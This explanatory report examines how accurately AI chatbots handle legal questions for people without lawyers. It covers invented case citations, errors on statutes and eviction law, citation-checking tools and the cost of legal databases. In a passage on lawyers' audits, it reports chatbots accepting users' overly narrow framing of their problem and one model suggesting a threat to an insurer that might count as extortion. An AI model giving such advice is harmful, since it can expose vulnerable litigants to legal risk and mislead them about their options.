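Dahl and colleagues report that refusals were rare overall and did not substantively affect their findings. On individual tasks, though, a low error rate may reflect refusals rather than knowledge. A refusal still benefits the user in one way, since it gives them no invented quotation to include in a court filing.

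Differences in case age may also have made the Supreme Court's advantage look smaller than it is. The Supreme Court sample goes back to the 1790s, while the district court sample starts in 1932, and the models did poorly on very old Supreme Court cases.

Questions about a case's central holding are closer to what a litigant needs, and they avoid the problem of counting courts. GPT-4 contradicted itself on at least 60 percent of Supreme Court cases, 83 percent of appeals court cases and 77 percent of district court cases. The researchers used only 100 cases from each level, so the six-point difference between the two lower levels could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the Supreme Court and the other courts is too large for chance to explain.

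The results suggest that the models did worse on lower court decisions than on Supreme Court decisions, but they do not show that the models did worse on trial court decisions than on appeals court decisions. Dahl and colleagues did not test the models on state trial court decisions, so the expectation that models do even worse there rests on the theory about rare facts.

### Circuits, years and famous cases

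Comparing courts at the same level avoids some of these difficulties. The courts of appeals are divided into circuits, most of which cover a group of states. Dahl and colleagues compared the circuits using cases decided after 1981. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit (which includes California), the Second (New York), the Third (Pennsylvania and Delaware) and the First (Maine). They tended to do worst on circuits in the middle of the country.

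The researchers think this pattern fits the influence of the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits. The Second is important in financial law and the Third in corporate law, while the Ninth handles more cases than any other circuit. But the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers often consider the most influential. Dahl and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and do not explain it. It counts against any simple claim that models do better on more important courts, although a court's reputation is not the same as how often other texts mention its typical decision.

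Among Supreme Court cases, errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. The theory about rare facts could explain the weakness on new cases, since other courts and writers have had little time to discuss them. That weakness also matters in routine cases, where a tenant or debtor may need to know about a recent change in the law.

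The study measured how often later decisions cite a case only for Supreme Court cases, using a score called PageRank. A case scores highly if many other cases cite it, especially cases that are themselves highly cited. Errors fell as scores rose. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the fall became much steeper at around the 90th percentile, so these three models made noticeably fewer errors on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. Llama 2 did not show this sharp change.

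This is the best direct evidence for the premise, but it supports a narrower version. The models were much more accurate on a small group of famous cases than on the rest, and among the rest, prominence mattered less. A litigant who relied on a moderately well-known case might have been only slightly safer than one who relied on an obscure case. Age might also explain part of the relationship between prominence and accuracy, because a decision from the 1960s has had decades to collect citations and comes from the period on which the models did best.

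Even the least prominent cases in this ranking are Supreme Court decisions. A little-cited one may still appear in textbooks, histories and several free databases, so the curve is a poor guide to how models handle a county judge's unpublished ruling.

### Invented citations in newer models

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) at Princeton University took court filings that contained AI hallucinations and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced them. They gave the prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default model for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so people without lawyers are likely to have used these models.

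The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked them up in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted only invented citations, so their figures don't include misstatements of the law.

The GPT-3.5 models invented around 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for early versions of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. The difference between the best GPT-4o version and GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). A shorter account, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, concludes that free and low-cost models are probably not improving on this measure. That fits the period after mid-2024, but GPT-5.1 still invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5.

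Even a low rate of invented citations can mean a high risk per document. If each model wrote one document per prompt, the average document had about 11 citations. The table shows the chance that a document contains at least one invented citation, assuming each citation is equally likely to be invented and errors are independent.

| Share of citations invented | At least one in 10 citations | At least one in 20 citations |
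|---|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5, approximate) | 94% | More than 99% |
| 1.23% (early GPT-4o) | 12% | 22% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 74% |

At GPT-5.1's rate, the chance that ten citations are all real is 0.9343 to the tenth power, or about 51 percent, which leaves a 49 percent chance that at least one is invented. In practice, the errors probably cluster, because a model that lacks relevant cases on a topic may invent several in the same document. The chance of at least one invention would then be lower than in the table, but documents with invented cases would tend to contain more of them. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which increases the risk even if the rate stays the same.

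The models' choice of cases changed too. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other decisions, so it mostly relied on landmarks. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. The GPT-4o family cited the least famous cases and also included the models that invented the fewest citations. A newer model can therefore cite less famous law than an older one while inventing fewer citations. This does not refute the premise that errors rise as cases become less cited, because GPT-4o was a better model in general and might still have made more errors on obscure cases than on famous ones.

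Liu and colleagues do not break down the invented citations by court level or by how often courts cite the case. The second breakdown would be impossible, since a case that does not exist has no citation count. To test whether current models make more errors on less-cited cases, researchers would have to start with a list of real cases, famous and obscure, and ask about each one, as Dahl and colleagues did.

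The two designs also differ in who chooses the cases. Dahl and colleagues chose them, and GPT-4 gave the wrong citation for more than 60 percent of the Supreme Court cases they asked about. A model that drafts its own argument can use cases that appear often in its training data, so it should make fewer errors. An unrepresented litigant may face both situations. Ana might ask the chatbot to find a case that supports her defense, but she might also ask about a case that her landlord's lawyer cited in a motion, which few other texts may mention.

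The Princeton figures could be too high or too low for ordinary users. All the prompts came from filings in which AI had already made errors, so they may concern topics on which models are especially likely to invent cases. On the other hand, the published examples are neater than most people's questions, since they name the exact document to write, list the relevant facts in numbered points and ask the model to cite cases. Both examples are about a federal plaintiff who objects to losing a fee waiver, which is unlike an eviction or a debt suit.

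The researchers also don't say, in either of their accounts, whether the models could search the web. If search was off, a free user whose chatbot did search might have seen fewer invented citations than the experiment suggests. The result for GPT-5.1 is more troubling if search was on, because the model invented about one citation in fifteen when it could have looked them up.

### What search can and can't fix

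Dahl and colleagues expected that models connected to a legal database would soon solve, or at least hide, many of the errors found in their study. A database can easily supply the name of a court, an opinion's author or a page number, whether the case is famous or not. Stating what a case decided is harder, because the model has to find the right decision and interpret it correctly.

Early tests of commercial legal research products, which search a company's own collection of cases, support this distinction. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and several members of the same Stanford team reported that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The tools still did better than GPT-4 working without a legal database. The tests were run in 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how the companies' current products perform.

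Search may also help less with the law that models find hardest. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct case citations from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. They could not find 2,854 (about 10 percent) on CourtListener. Most of the missing ones used Westlaw or Lexis reference numbers, which commercial databases assign to decisions, including many that never appear in a printed reporter. A free chatbot that searches only public websites may therefore miss a real but obscure decision that a lawyer's paid tool can retrieve, while both would easily find a landmark case. Search could make AI more accurate for everyone and still leave the largest gap between free and paid tools on the least-cited law.

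## How accurate is AI on everyday law?

Tenants and debtors tend to ask about a deadline, a deposit or a missing document, and they rarely need to cite a court decision. The answers are usually in statutes and forms, and researchers have tested AI less on these than on case law. In one study, leading models from late 2024 got something wrong in about half of their answers, although they almost never invented a law. Giving a model the right statute prevents many errors, but not all. Lawyers who read chatbot conversations have also found that chatbots don't ask for facts they need.

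### What routine cases turn on

A debt case may need no case law at all. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied suits by debt buyers, which are companies that purchase unpaid debts and try to collect them. Before the Superior Court of Los Angeles gives a debt buyer a default judgment, its staff check seven requirements:

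- The company is asking for no more than it claimed in its complaint.
- A contract or account statement shows that the person agreed to the debt.
- Someone who knows the business records has signed a sworn declaration.
- Evidence supports the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt.
- The company sued within four years of the last payment.
- Evidence supports the debtor's last known address.
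- The papers name every company that has bought the debt since the lender wrote it off.

Most of these rules come from a few sections of the California Civil Code, and a reviewer can check them by reading the file. The court still misses problems. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which it had granted judgment. In 4 percent, a defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 percent, an inconsistency should have reduced the amount.

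Evictions also depend heavily on statutes. For the Legal Services Corporation's database of eviction law, legally trained researchers answered practical questions for each state and cited the statutes supporting their answers. Ana's answer form similarly calls for facts rather than precedents.

Case law still matters in some routine cases. The Los Angeles checklist is for uncontested suits, and even there several judges were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rule, which limits the use of out-of-court statements. A debtor who fought such a suit might need to know how other courts have read the rule. Custody statutes usually set a broad standard, such as the child's best interests, and earlier decisions help show what it means.

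Routine cases probably depend on statutes, forms and local rules, some of which few texts mention, and mostly not on the least-cited case law. The federal case-law results don't measure how well AI handles those statutes, forms and rules.

### One hundred problems from Reddit

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) used 100 problems posted on r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum, with 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. The researchers rewrote each post as a short scenario with a question, removed clues to its location, and asked about it as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney.

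The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ran the leading chatbots in late 2024. Each had to answer the question, cite the exact section of a law that supported the answer, and summarize that section. The researchers ran each query ten times and kept the most common reply, which left 900 answers to grade.

Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, compared the summaries with the cited sections. They called an error minor if the summary was still accurate in most essential respects, and major otherwise. On a subset that both graded, their agreement was substantial but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

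| Place | Any error | Major error | Any error, housing only | Major error, housing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% | 29% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% | 41% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% | 61% |

Housing had the highest error rate of the four topics, at 65 percent across the three cities, and employment the lowest, at 44 percent. The differences between cities were too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o made major errors in 13 percent of its answers about Los Angeles, 40 percent about London and 38 percent about Sydney.

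The models could also reply that no written law applied. Curran and colleagues counted these replies in the total but not as errors, which made Gemini look more accurate than it was, because it gave this reply a quarter of the time. When Gemini named a law, it made an error in 71 percent of answers, compared with 56 percent for Claude and 54 percent for GPT-4o.

Companies have since replaced all three models. The researchers also queried them through developer interfaces rather than the consumer apps, which can now search the web. Current chatbots probably make fewer of these errors.

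### What the lawyers marked as wrong

In one scenario, a Los Angeles landlord had not returned a tenant's security deposit 45 days after the lease ended, and the model was asked how long the landlord could keep it. The model answered that California landlords have 21 days after the tenant moves out. It summarized the rule correctly but cited section 1950.5(g)(1) of the Civil Code instead of (h)(1), so the lawyers marked the answer as a minor error. The tenant would have learned the right deadline and could have found the rule a few lines further down the page.

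The model made a major error in a Sydney scenario about a person facing serious criminal charges who was considering fleeing before the final court date. It said the court could issue an arrest warrant and cited section 176(1) of a New South Wales sentencing law. That section exists, but it covers offenders who ask a court to review the cancellation of their parole, not defendants who flee.

Both answers cited real laws. Only 0.5 percent of the answers, or four or five out of 900, cited a law that did not exist. More than half of all the answers contained an error, so about 99 in 100 errors involved a real law. In these, the model gave the wrong section number or misstated the section's contents. Counting invented citations would miss nearly all of the errors.

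The error rates don't measure how many people would have received bad advice, because the lawyers graded the summary of the law and not the answer to the question. The deposit answer counts toward the 45 percent for Los Angeles even though its advice was right. Even a major error can come with sound advice, since a court can normally issue a warrant for a defendant who flees, whatever section 176 provides. The share of people misled was therefore probably lower than the error rates in the table. Someone who quoted the wrong section to a landlord or judge could still lose credibility.

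Curran and colleagues also found that the more often a model's ten replies matched word for word, the less likely a reply was to contain an error. The rank correlation was −0.89, where −1 would mean that errors always fell as agreement rose. A chatbot company could use low agreement to flag doubtful answers. Users would find this harder, because the researchers had set the models to vary their wording as little as possible, and an ordinary chatbot may word the same correct answer differently each time.

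### Why Sydney had more errors

Curran and colleagues suggest that models know less about the law of smaller places because fewer websites discuss it. California has about 39 million people, while New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, has about 8 million. The results within Sydney also fit this idea. The models made errors in 39 percent of the answers that cited the Fair Work Act, a federal law that covers all of Australia, and in all 32 answers that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act.

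The models did worse on London than on Los Angeles, even though England and Wales have many more people than California, so population can't be the whole explanation. The way a place organizes its laws may matter too. The Los Angeles answers cited 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London, and more than half of the Los Angeles citations were to four large state codes. Naming the right law may be easier when most family questions fall under the California Family Code than when they fall under several separate acts. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not test either explanation.

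A newer study of the same area of law, *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the source text helps. The researchers wrote 2,000 questions about renting in New South Wales and held back 300 as a final test. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and gave it passages retrieved from the state's tenancy materials. It reached the right substantive answer 82 percent of the time. The two studies graded different things, so we can't compare their error rates directly. Still, a small model with the right materials did well on a subject where much larger models had done very badly without such materials.

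Two legal experts also checked each response for serious failures, including false legal information, rules from the wrong kind of tenancy, unsupported deadlines, and answers given when the system should have asked a question or sent the user to a person. Liang and colleagues then added safeguards, such as checking each statement against the cited source and explicitly deciding whether to answer.

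| Measure | Retrieval alone | With all safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Right substantive answer | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| At least one serious failure | 20.7% | 5.7% |
| Right choice to answer, ask, decline or refer | 68.3% | 88.7% |
| Met every requirement | 58.7% | 82.3% |

The safeguards barely changed accuracy but removed almost three-quarters of the serious failures. A tenant comparing the systems with and without safeguards by accuracy alone would see no real difference. Even with the safeguards, answers about ending a tenancy and disputes, the topic closest to eviction, were the least likely to meet every requirement.

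### Eviction law with and without the statute

Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, directly measured the effect of the source text. They used the Legal Services Corporation's eviction database to build Housing Statute QA, a test of 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in more than 50 US jurisdictions. Some questions were already in yes-or-no form, and others were made by splitting multiple-choice questions into separate questions that each asked whether one option was true.

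The researchers tested the model with no statute, with a statute that search software had found, and with the statute that the database's researchers had relied on.

| What the model had | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 59% |
| Statute found by search | 72% | 70% (best search method) |
| Correct statute | 78% | 75% |

GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance when it answered from memory. Giving it search results provided most of the improvement that giving it the correct statute did, although even the best search method returned no relevant statute in its top ten results for about three in ten questions. The experiment also made searching easier by including only statutes from the right state, while a chatbot searching the web for a real user has to exclude other states' laws too.

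GPT-4o-mini got 22 percent of the questions wrong even when it was given the correct statute, so finding the law is only part of the problem. Both models were small ones from 2024, and a stronger model should read statutes better. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 78 of the same questions along with the statutes. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered directly, they scored 17 and 32 on a scale where random guessing would score about 50. But Dou and colleagues deliberately picked hard questions, and scores this far below guessing suggest that they picked ones that mislead models. We therefore can't infer from these scores how often newer models misread housing law in general. The hard questions came with shorter statutes, on average about a quarter as long as those in the full set.

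Software can guarantee that a cited provision exists, but not that it is the right one. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) tested versions of an AI model on Ontario's tenancy act. The best version combined extra training with retrieval and could cite only real provisions, but it matched the correct citation exactly on only 48 percent of questions. This figure is rough because the test used a small model and had only 27 questions.

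### Differences between states

Housing law varies widely by state. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, found that 183 of the 226 distinct questions they took from Housing Statute QA had different answers in different places. A model that has learned the usual American rule will be wrong in many states.

Heimann and Jacob, who work at a legal AI company, trained models on 1,176 of these facts. They scored how well a model could separate true from false answers to the same question, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method raised one model's score from 0.56 to 0.77 on the facts it had studied, but only from 0.54 to 0.60 on facts held out of training. They had chosen facts about which this model had no confident belief, so low starting scores were expected. The small gain on the held-out facts suggests that learning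 one state's eviction rules does little to help a model guess another's, as the theory about arbitrary facts would predict.

Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested five models on unemployment insurance, another area of everyday law. They drew 3,700 questions from a comparison of state laws that lawyers at the US Department of Labor update every year. The best model, working with retrieval, was right 68 percent of the time. State results ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas, on a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false "yes" answers. Virginia has almost three times as many people as Arkansas, so the larger state did not have the advantage, at least with retrieval.

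Some apparent errors in such tests are mistakes in the answer key. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) used the same Department of Labor material to test a search system designed around the structure of statutes. The system scored 83 percent, ahead of AI products from Westlaw and Lexis. It also found valid provisions that the government's lawyers had missed despite having months to survey state law, and correcting the key raised its score to 92 percent.

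### Questions that lawyers have tidied

All of these tests used cleaner questions than a worried tenant would write. Curran and colleagues cut each Reddit post down to two or three neutral sentences. The average question in Housing Statute QA is about a dozen words long. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simpler than many renters' stories.

Lou and Shin make this objection to legal benchmarks in general. In one experiment they cite, retired judges compared claims that lawyers and members of the public had written from the same facts, without knowing who wrote each one. The judges rated the public's claims lower on average, though there were exceptions in both groups.

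Lou and Shin also ran a small test of their own. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions, and gave them to three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. They then made the questions messier in three ways:

- They put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word.
- They placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it.
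- They inserted two scenery sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices.

The three models were generally less accurate on messy questions than on clean ones, and their ranking changed. The best model on clean questions was not always the best on messy ones, so a tenant can't safely choose a chatbot by its score on a standard legal test.

The test is too small to show how large the effect is. With 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The test also differs from everyday use, since few people make a mistake in every second word and some of the exam questions concern Swiss law. But it may understate the problem of irrelevant details, because the ones it adds are scenery, which is easy to ignore. Lou and Shin expect more trouble from details that sound relevant but aren't, such as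 a tenant's old argument with the landlord, and a real tenant's story is more likely to include those. They describe the experiment as a way to start discussion and draw no firm conclusions from it. It also doesn't test what happens when a question leaves out an important fact.

### What four lawyers noticed

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) examines longer conversations. Most US states let anyone explain the law in general but allow only lawyers to apply it to a particular person's situation. The researchers collected 65 court decisions about people who had broken this rule, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each decision into a first-person story followed by three requests. In one, an Ohio couple facing foreclosure ask the chatbot which documents to file, then ask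 it to write them, then ask which legal authorities to cite.

The team gave these conversations to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, including the free and top paid models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An AI classifier judged that 58 percent of the 26,910 responses gave legal advice of a kind reserved for lawyers. Newer models did so more often. The figure doesn't measure whether the advice was good. People who can't get a lawyer may also want this kind of help.

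To assess quality, the researchers asked four attorneys (one in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury) to each read ten chatbot conversations based on two court cases in their field. The attorneys found some false statements, including a recommendation by a 2023 DeepSeek model to submit documents that don't exist. But much of their criticism was about how the chatbots handled the conversation.

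One failure was that chatbots didn't ask users for relevant facts. A personal injury attorney noted that they didn't ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries. People without legal training tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them, so a lawyer has to ask about the rest. A chatbot could describe the law correctly and still lead such a person to claim far too little.

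Chatbots also accepted the user's view of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop a sheriff's sale of their house, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested methods such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would have started with the family's finances, to find out whether they could qualify for an alternative to foreclosure and whether a delay would help them, perhaps by giving them time to sell the house for more. If not, stopping the sale might gain them nothing. Dahl and colleagues had found that older models accepted false statements about case law, whereas here the models accepted a question that contained nothing false but was too narrow.

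Some of the responses were risky in themselves. Llama 4 Scout suggested threatening to report an insurer to the state's insurance department, which the reviewing attorney said might be considered extortion. In another conversation, a chatbot asked an immigrant about arrests and overstayed visas, although a chatbot conversation lacks the legal protection of one with a lawyer.

These reviews show what can go wrong, but not how often. Four attorneys read a small number of conversations, some of them with models that few people still use. They compared the chatbots with competent lawyers, not with having no help. They praised some responses for encouraging people to seek help and listing resources. The user's messages were scripted in advance, so if a chatbot asked a good question, the next message ignored it. The audit therefore can't show whether the advice would have improved after a reply.

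The tenancy experiment in New South Wales suggests that developers can fix part of this. With all its safeguards, the system chose correctly between answering, asking for more information, declining and referring in 89 percent of cases, up from 68 percent. A chatbot with similar safeguards should ask Ana how she received the court papers before giving her a deadline.

### Debt, small claims and local procedure

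No published test appears to measure how accurately chatbots answer questions about US debt suits, small claims or the procedures of a particular local court. These areas account for a large share of the cases in which people have no lawyer.

The closest work on debt is the Los Angeles study, which tested a tool for court staff. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks a case file, about 55 pages on average, against the seven requirements and links to the supporting passage for each. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster on the average requirement. The result suggests AI can help someone find a missing document or an expired deadline in a debt case. But legal experts had written the checklist, and the users had legal training. A debtor using a general chatbot would have neither the checklist nor the training,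 and would first have to know that the papers were worth checking. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases in that court.

The nearest equivalent to a study of small claims is *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which describes a chatbot for consumer complaints in India. Legal experts rated it on a five-point scale alongside ChatGPT, Claude and two Llama models. They rated it more helpful and briefer than the others, and about as accurate as the larger models. These ratings don't give an error rate, and American small claims courts have different rules.

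The theory about rare facts predicts that a model working from memory will do worst on local procedure. Curran and colleagues named cities in their questions partly so that local rules could matter, but they didn't report separate results for those rules. Researchers could fill this gap fairly cheaply by collecting fees, forms and deadlines from the websites of a few hundred courts, asking free chatbots about each one, and comparing the errors in large and small counties.

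## Can an unrepresented person check what AI cites?

If a chatbot made the same errors for a lawyer and for an unrepresented tenant, the tenant would be less likely to catch them. The lawyer can look up each case in Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases, and knows what to look for. The tenant has to rely on free sources, which work well for confirming that a famous case exists but less well for checking obscure cases or finding out whether a case is still valid law.

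### Five checks on one citation

Ana's chatbot cited *Delgado v. Harbor Terrace Apartments*, with a volume and page number. She first needs to know whether the case exists. CourtListener, a free database from the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a Citation Lookup page that opens the case a citation points to. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), it handles one citation at a time, so if Ana pastes in a whole page of text, it will look up only the first one. Software developers can check up to 250 citations at once through a separate service, which searches about 18.1 million citations. Google Scholar also has US court opinions for free.

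A failed search doesn't prove the chatbot invented the case. In Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, "not found" means the citation has a valid form but no match in CourtListener. The Princeton team found that this happens with about one in ten genuine citations in federal appeal briefs. Many of these use a Westlaw number, such as 2006 WL 644442, which a Westlaw subscriber can look up directly.

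Next, Ana has to check that the name and the number belong to the same case. Her lookup would open an unrelated dispute, and she would have to notice that the parties are different. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model attached the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* to 995 F.2d 348, which is the citation for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* That mismatch is obvious, but some harmless differences look suspicious to a beginner. A case name may be written in full or abbreviated, and some abbreviations fit several reporters. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to volumes from Ohio, Hawaii or New York.

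If a chatbot quotes a case, an unrepresented person can open a free copy of the opinion and search for the quoted words. In a 2025 filing in federal court in Colorado, a plaintiff attributed a sentence to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, that does not appear in the opinion. Searching a free copy would have revealed the error. Page numbers are harder to check. Lawyers are supposed to cite the exact page that supports a point, but free copies often lack the page numbers from the printed reporters, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' software retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

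Checking whether a case supports an argument requires reading the case. Westlaw and Lexis provide editors' short summaries of a case's legal points, which help readers find the right passage, but lawyers still make mistakes. In a Pennsylvania suit, a defendant's lawyer cited a real decision for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, but the decision contains no such rule. Ana's chatbot described another real decision as a ban on evicting tenants from uninhabitable homes. To catch that error, she would have to separate the court's rule from the background and from arguments the court rejected. The staff at the self-help center can't give legal advice, so they may not be able to tell her whether she has read the decision correctly.

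Finally, she has to find out whether the case is still good law, since a later court may have reversed or overruled it. Lawyers check this with a citator, such as Westlaw's KeyCite or Lexis's Shepard's, which tracks how later decisions have treated a case. CourtListener lists the opinions that cite a case but doesn't flag the ones that overrule it, according to Vaquill AI, a legal technology company. Someone reading *Chevron* there, a decision about federal agencies, would have to find and read *Loper Bright* (2024) to learn that the Supreme Court had overruled it. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

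This last check matters because, as Hicks reports, even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that courts have set aside. The check may be slightly easier for obscure cases, because so few later opinions cite them that a person can read every one. But a free list of those opinions may be incomplete, and a new statute can replace the rule in an old case.

For most questions about everyday law, the source to check is a statute, and access to statutes is much more equal. States publish theirs online, and govinfo.gov and Cornell University provide the federal ones for free. Ana can read the rule about her deadline as easily as her landlord's lawyer can. But CourtListener's lookup does not cover statutes, so she has to find the right section and read it herself.

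### What access costs

Commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 per search, according to Liu and colleagues, citing a county law library's 2023 material. Regular users usually subscribe instead. Many bar associations give their members free access to Fastcase or vLex, two cheaper databases, so even a lawyer with few clients may have a research tool that an unrepresented litigant lacks. Many public law libraries let visitors use Westlaw or Lexis for free, but a tenant with ten court days to respond to an eviction suit may lose a day's pay by going there.

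The federal courts sell access to their records through PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records). PACER charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents, and waives the bill for anyone whose charges total $30 or less in a quarter. It also charges for searches, with no maximum, even when they find nothing. A single research session can easily cost more than $100, according to *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away* (Reitman, 2026). Users can avoid the search charge if they know the court's own case number, but a standard citation doesn't include it.

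Several exceptions help people with little money:

- Court opinions are free.
- Anyone can view case information without charge at a federal courthouse.
- The parties to a case get one free copy of each new filing when the court notifies them of it electronically.
- Courts can exempt people who can't afford the fees, if they ask.

The exception for opinions is not clear-cut, because judges have discretion over what counts as one. The Indiana Lawyer's *Questions about PACER fees swirling in court disputes* describes a suit by a woman who argued that PACER had wrongly charged people for opinions. The judge ruled against her, and PACER charged 60 cents for the six-page ruling.

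On January 1, 2027, PACER's price will rise from 10 to 12 cents a page and its fee waiver from $30 to $40 a quarter, according to U.S. Courts' *PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026). Light users will gain a little, since the waiver will cover 333 pages instead of 300. Three-quarters of users already pay nothing in a given quarter, according to PACER's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

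PACER's fees are therefore a small obstacle for someone checking a few federal cases. They matter more to legal aid groups, journalists and researchers, who need many documents. PACER also doesn't cover state courts, so Ana couldn't use it to check a California decision. CourtListener does have state court opinions and plans to add case records from courts in five states.

### How well AI checks citations

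AI could also do some of the checking. To test this, Liu and colleagues at Princeton built LePhantomCite, a collection of 1,300 short legal texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts are AI models' descriptions of what a case decided, taken from a study by Dahl and colleagues. Liu's team checked these against Westlaw and found only 42 that were correct. Dahl's team had checked for contradictions and found no error in 115 of the 300, so that method missed many false answers.

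The errors are of five types: a citation that doesn't exist, a name and number from different cases, a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a misstatement of what the case says. The researchers measured how well AI models could find them in 390 of the texts, using three scores:

- Recall is the share of the errors that the model finds.
- Precision is the share of the model's warnings that are correct.
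- F1 combines the two (it is twice their product divided by their sum) and is high only when both are high.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, with search | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with search | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

With search, the models could look up citations and read opinions on CourtListener, and search the web. This helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but most of its warnings were still wrong. At these rates, in documents with 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and give about 120 false warnings. Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, would find about 63 and give about 20.

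A lawyer with Westlaw might prefer GPT-5 because they can dismiss a false warning in a minute or two. Ana can't do that so easily, and she might delete a good case because the software flagged it. The tool is therefore more useful to the person who already has better access.

The models also found some types of error much more often than others. The table shows recall for the two strongest systems.

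| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Citation doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and number from different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated case | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |

The results on wrong pages were poor largely because free copies lack page numbers. The perfect score on nonexistent citations probably overstates how well GPT-5 would do in practice. To make sure these citations were false, the researchers used reporters that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, and a model could reject those without searching. Chatbots usually invent a believable page in a real reporter, which is harder to catch.

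Real documents are also longer than the excerpts tested. Half of the excerpts had two citations or fewer, yet GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit in 29.5 percent of the tests. One brief in the researchers' collection had more than 1,000 citations.

Still, the AI found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made themselves, including a brief that misspelled *Plyler v. Doe*, a landmark Supreme Court case. Software that checks citations could help even people who never use a chatbot.

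### Real cases that look invented

For obscure law, the most important result is how the models handled 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as false, compared with 25.0 percent for GPT-5 and about 11 percent for Claude Code. The weaker models seem to have flagged cases as invented because a free database lacked them. An unrepresented person with only a search tool might easily make the same mistake.

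Because the missing cases are mostly obscure, someone who cites a real but little-known case that fits their situation is more likely to get a false warning than someone who cites a famous one. These false warnings could become more common as chatbots cite lesser-known cases.

GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. One of the cases was *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 trial court decision with a Westlaw number. GPT-5 found nothing on CourtListener, then searched the web and found a document from another federal court that cited the case. A later search of Google Scholar also found nothing, but GPT-5 correctly concluded that the case was real and not in the free databases. Claude Code tended to search for the text of an opinion instead of its number, which can confirm that a case exists but not that the number is right.

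A patient litigant could do this too, though few would know that one court's documents can help confirm another court's decision. The method will become less reliable if invented citations spread through public court files, because a fake case may then appear in several documents.

The researchers altered only citations that CourtListener could find, so the test included no fake citations with believable Westlaw numbers. A model that trusted every such number would have made no mistakes on the 132 genuine citations. We therefore can't tell how often GPT-5 or Claude Code would accept an invented case with a Westlaw number, the mistake that could expose a litigant to a sanction.

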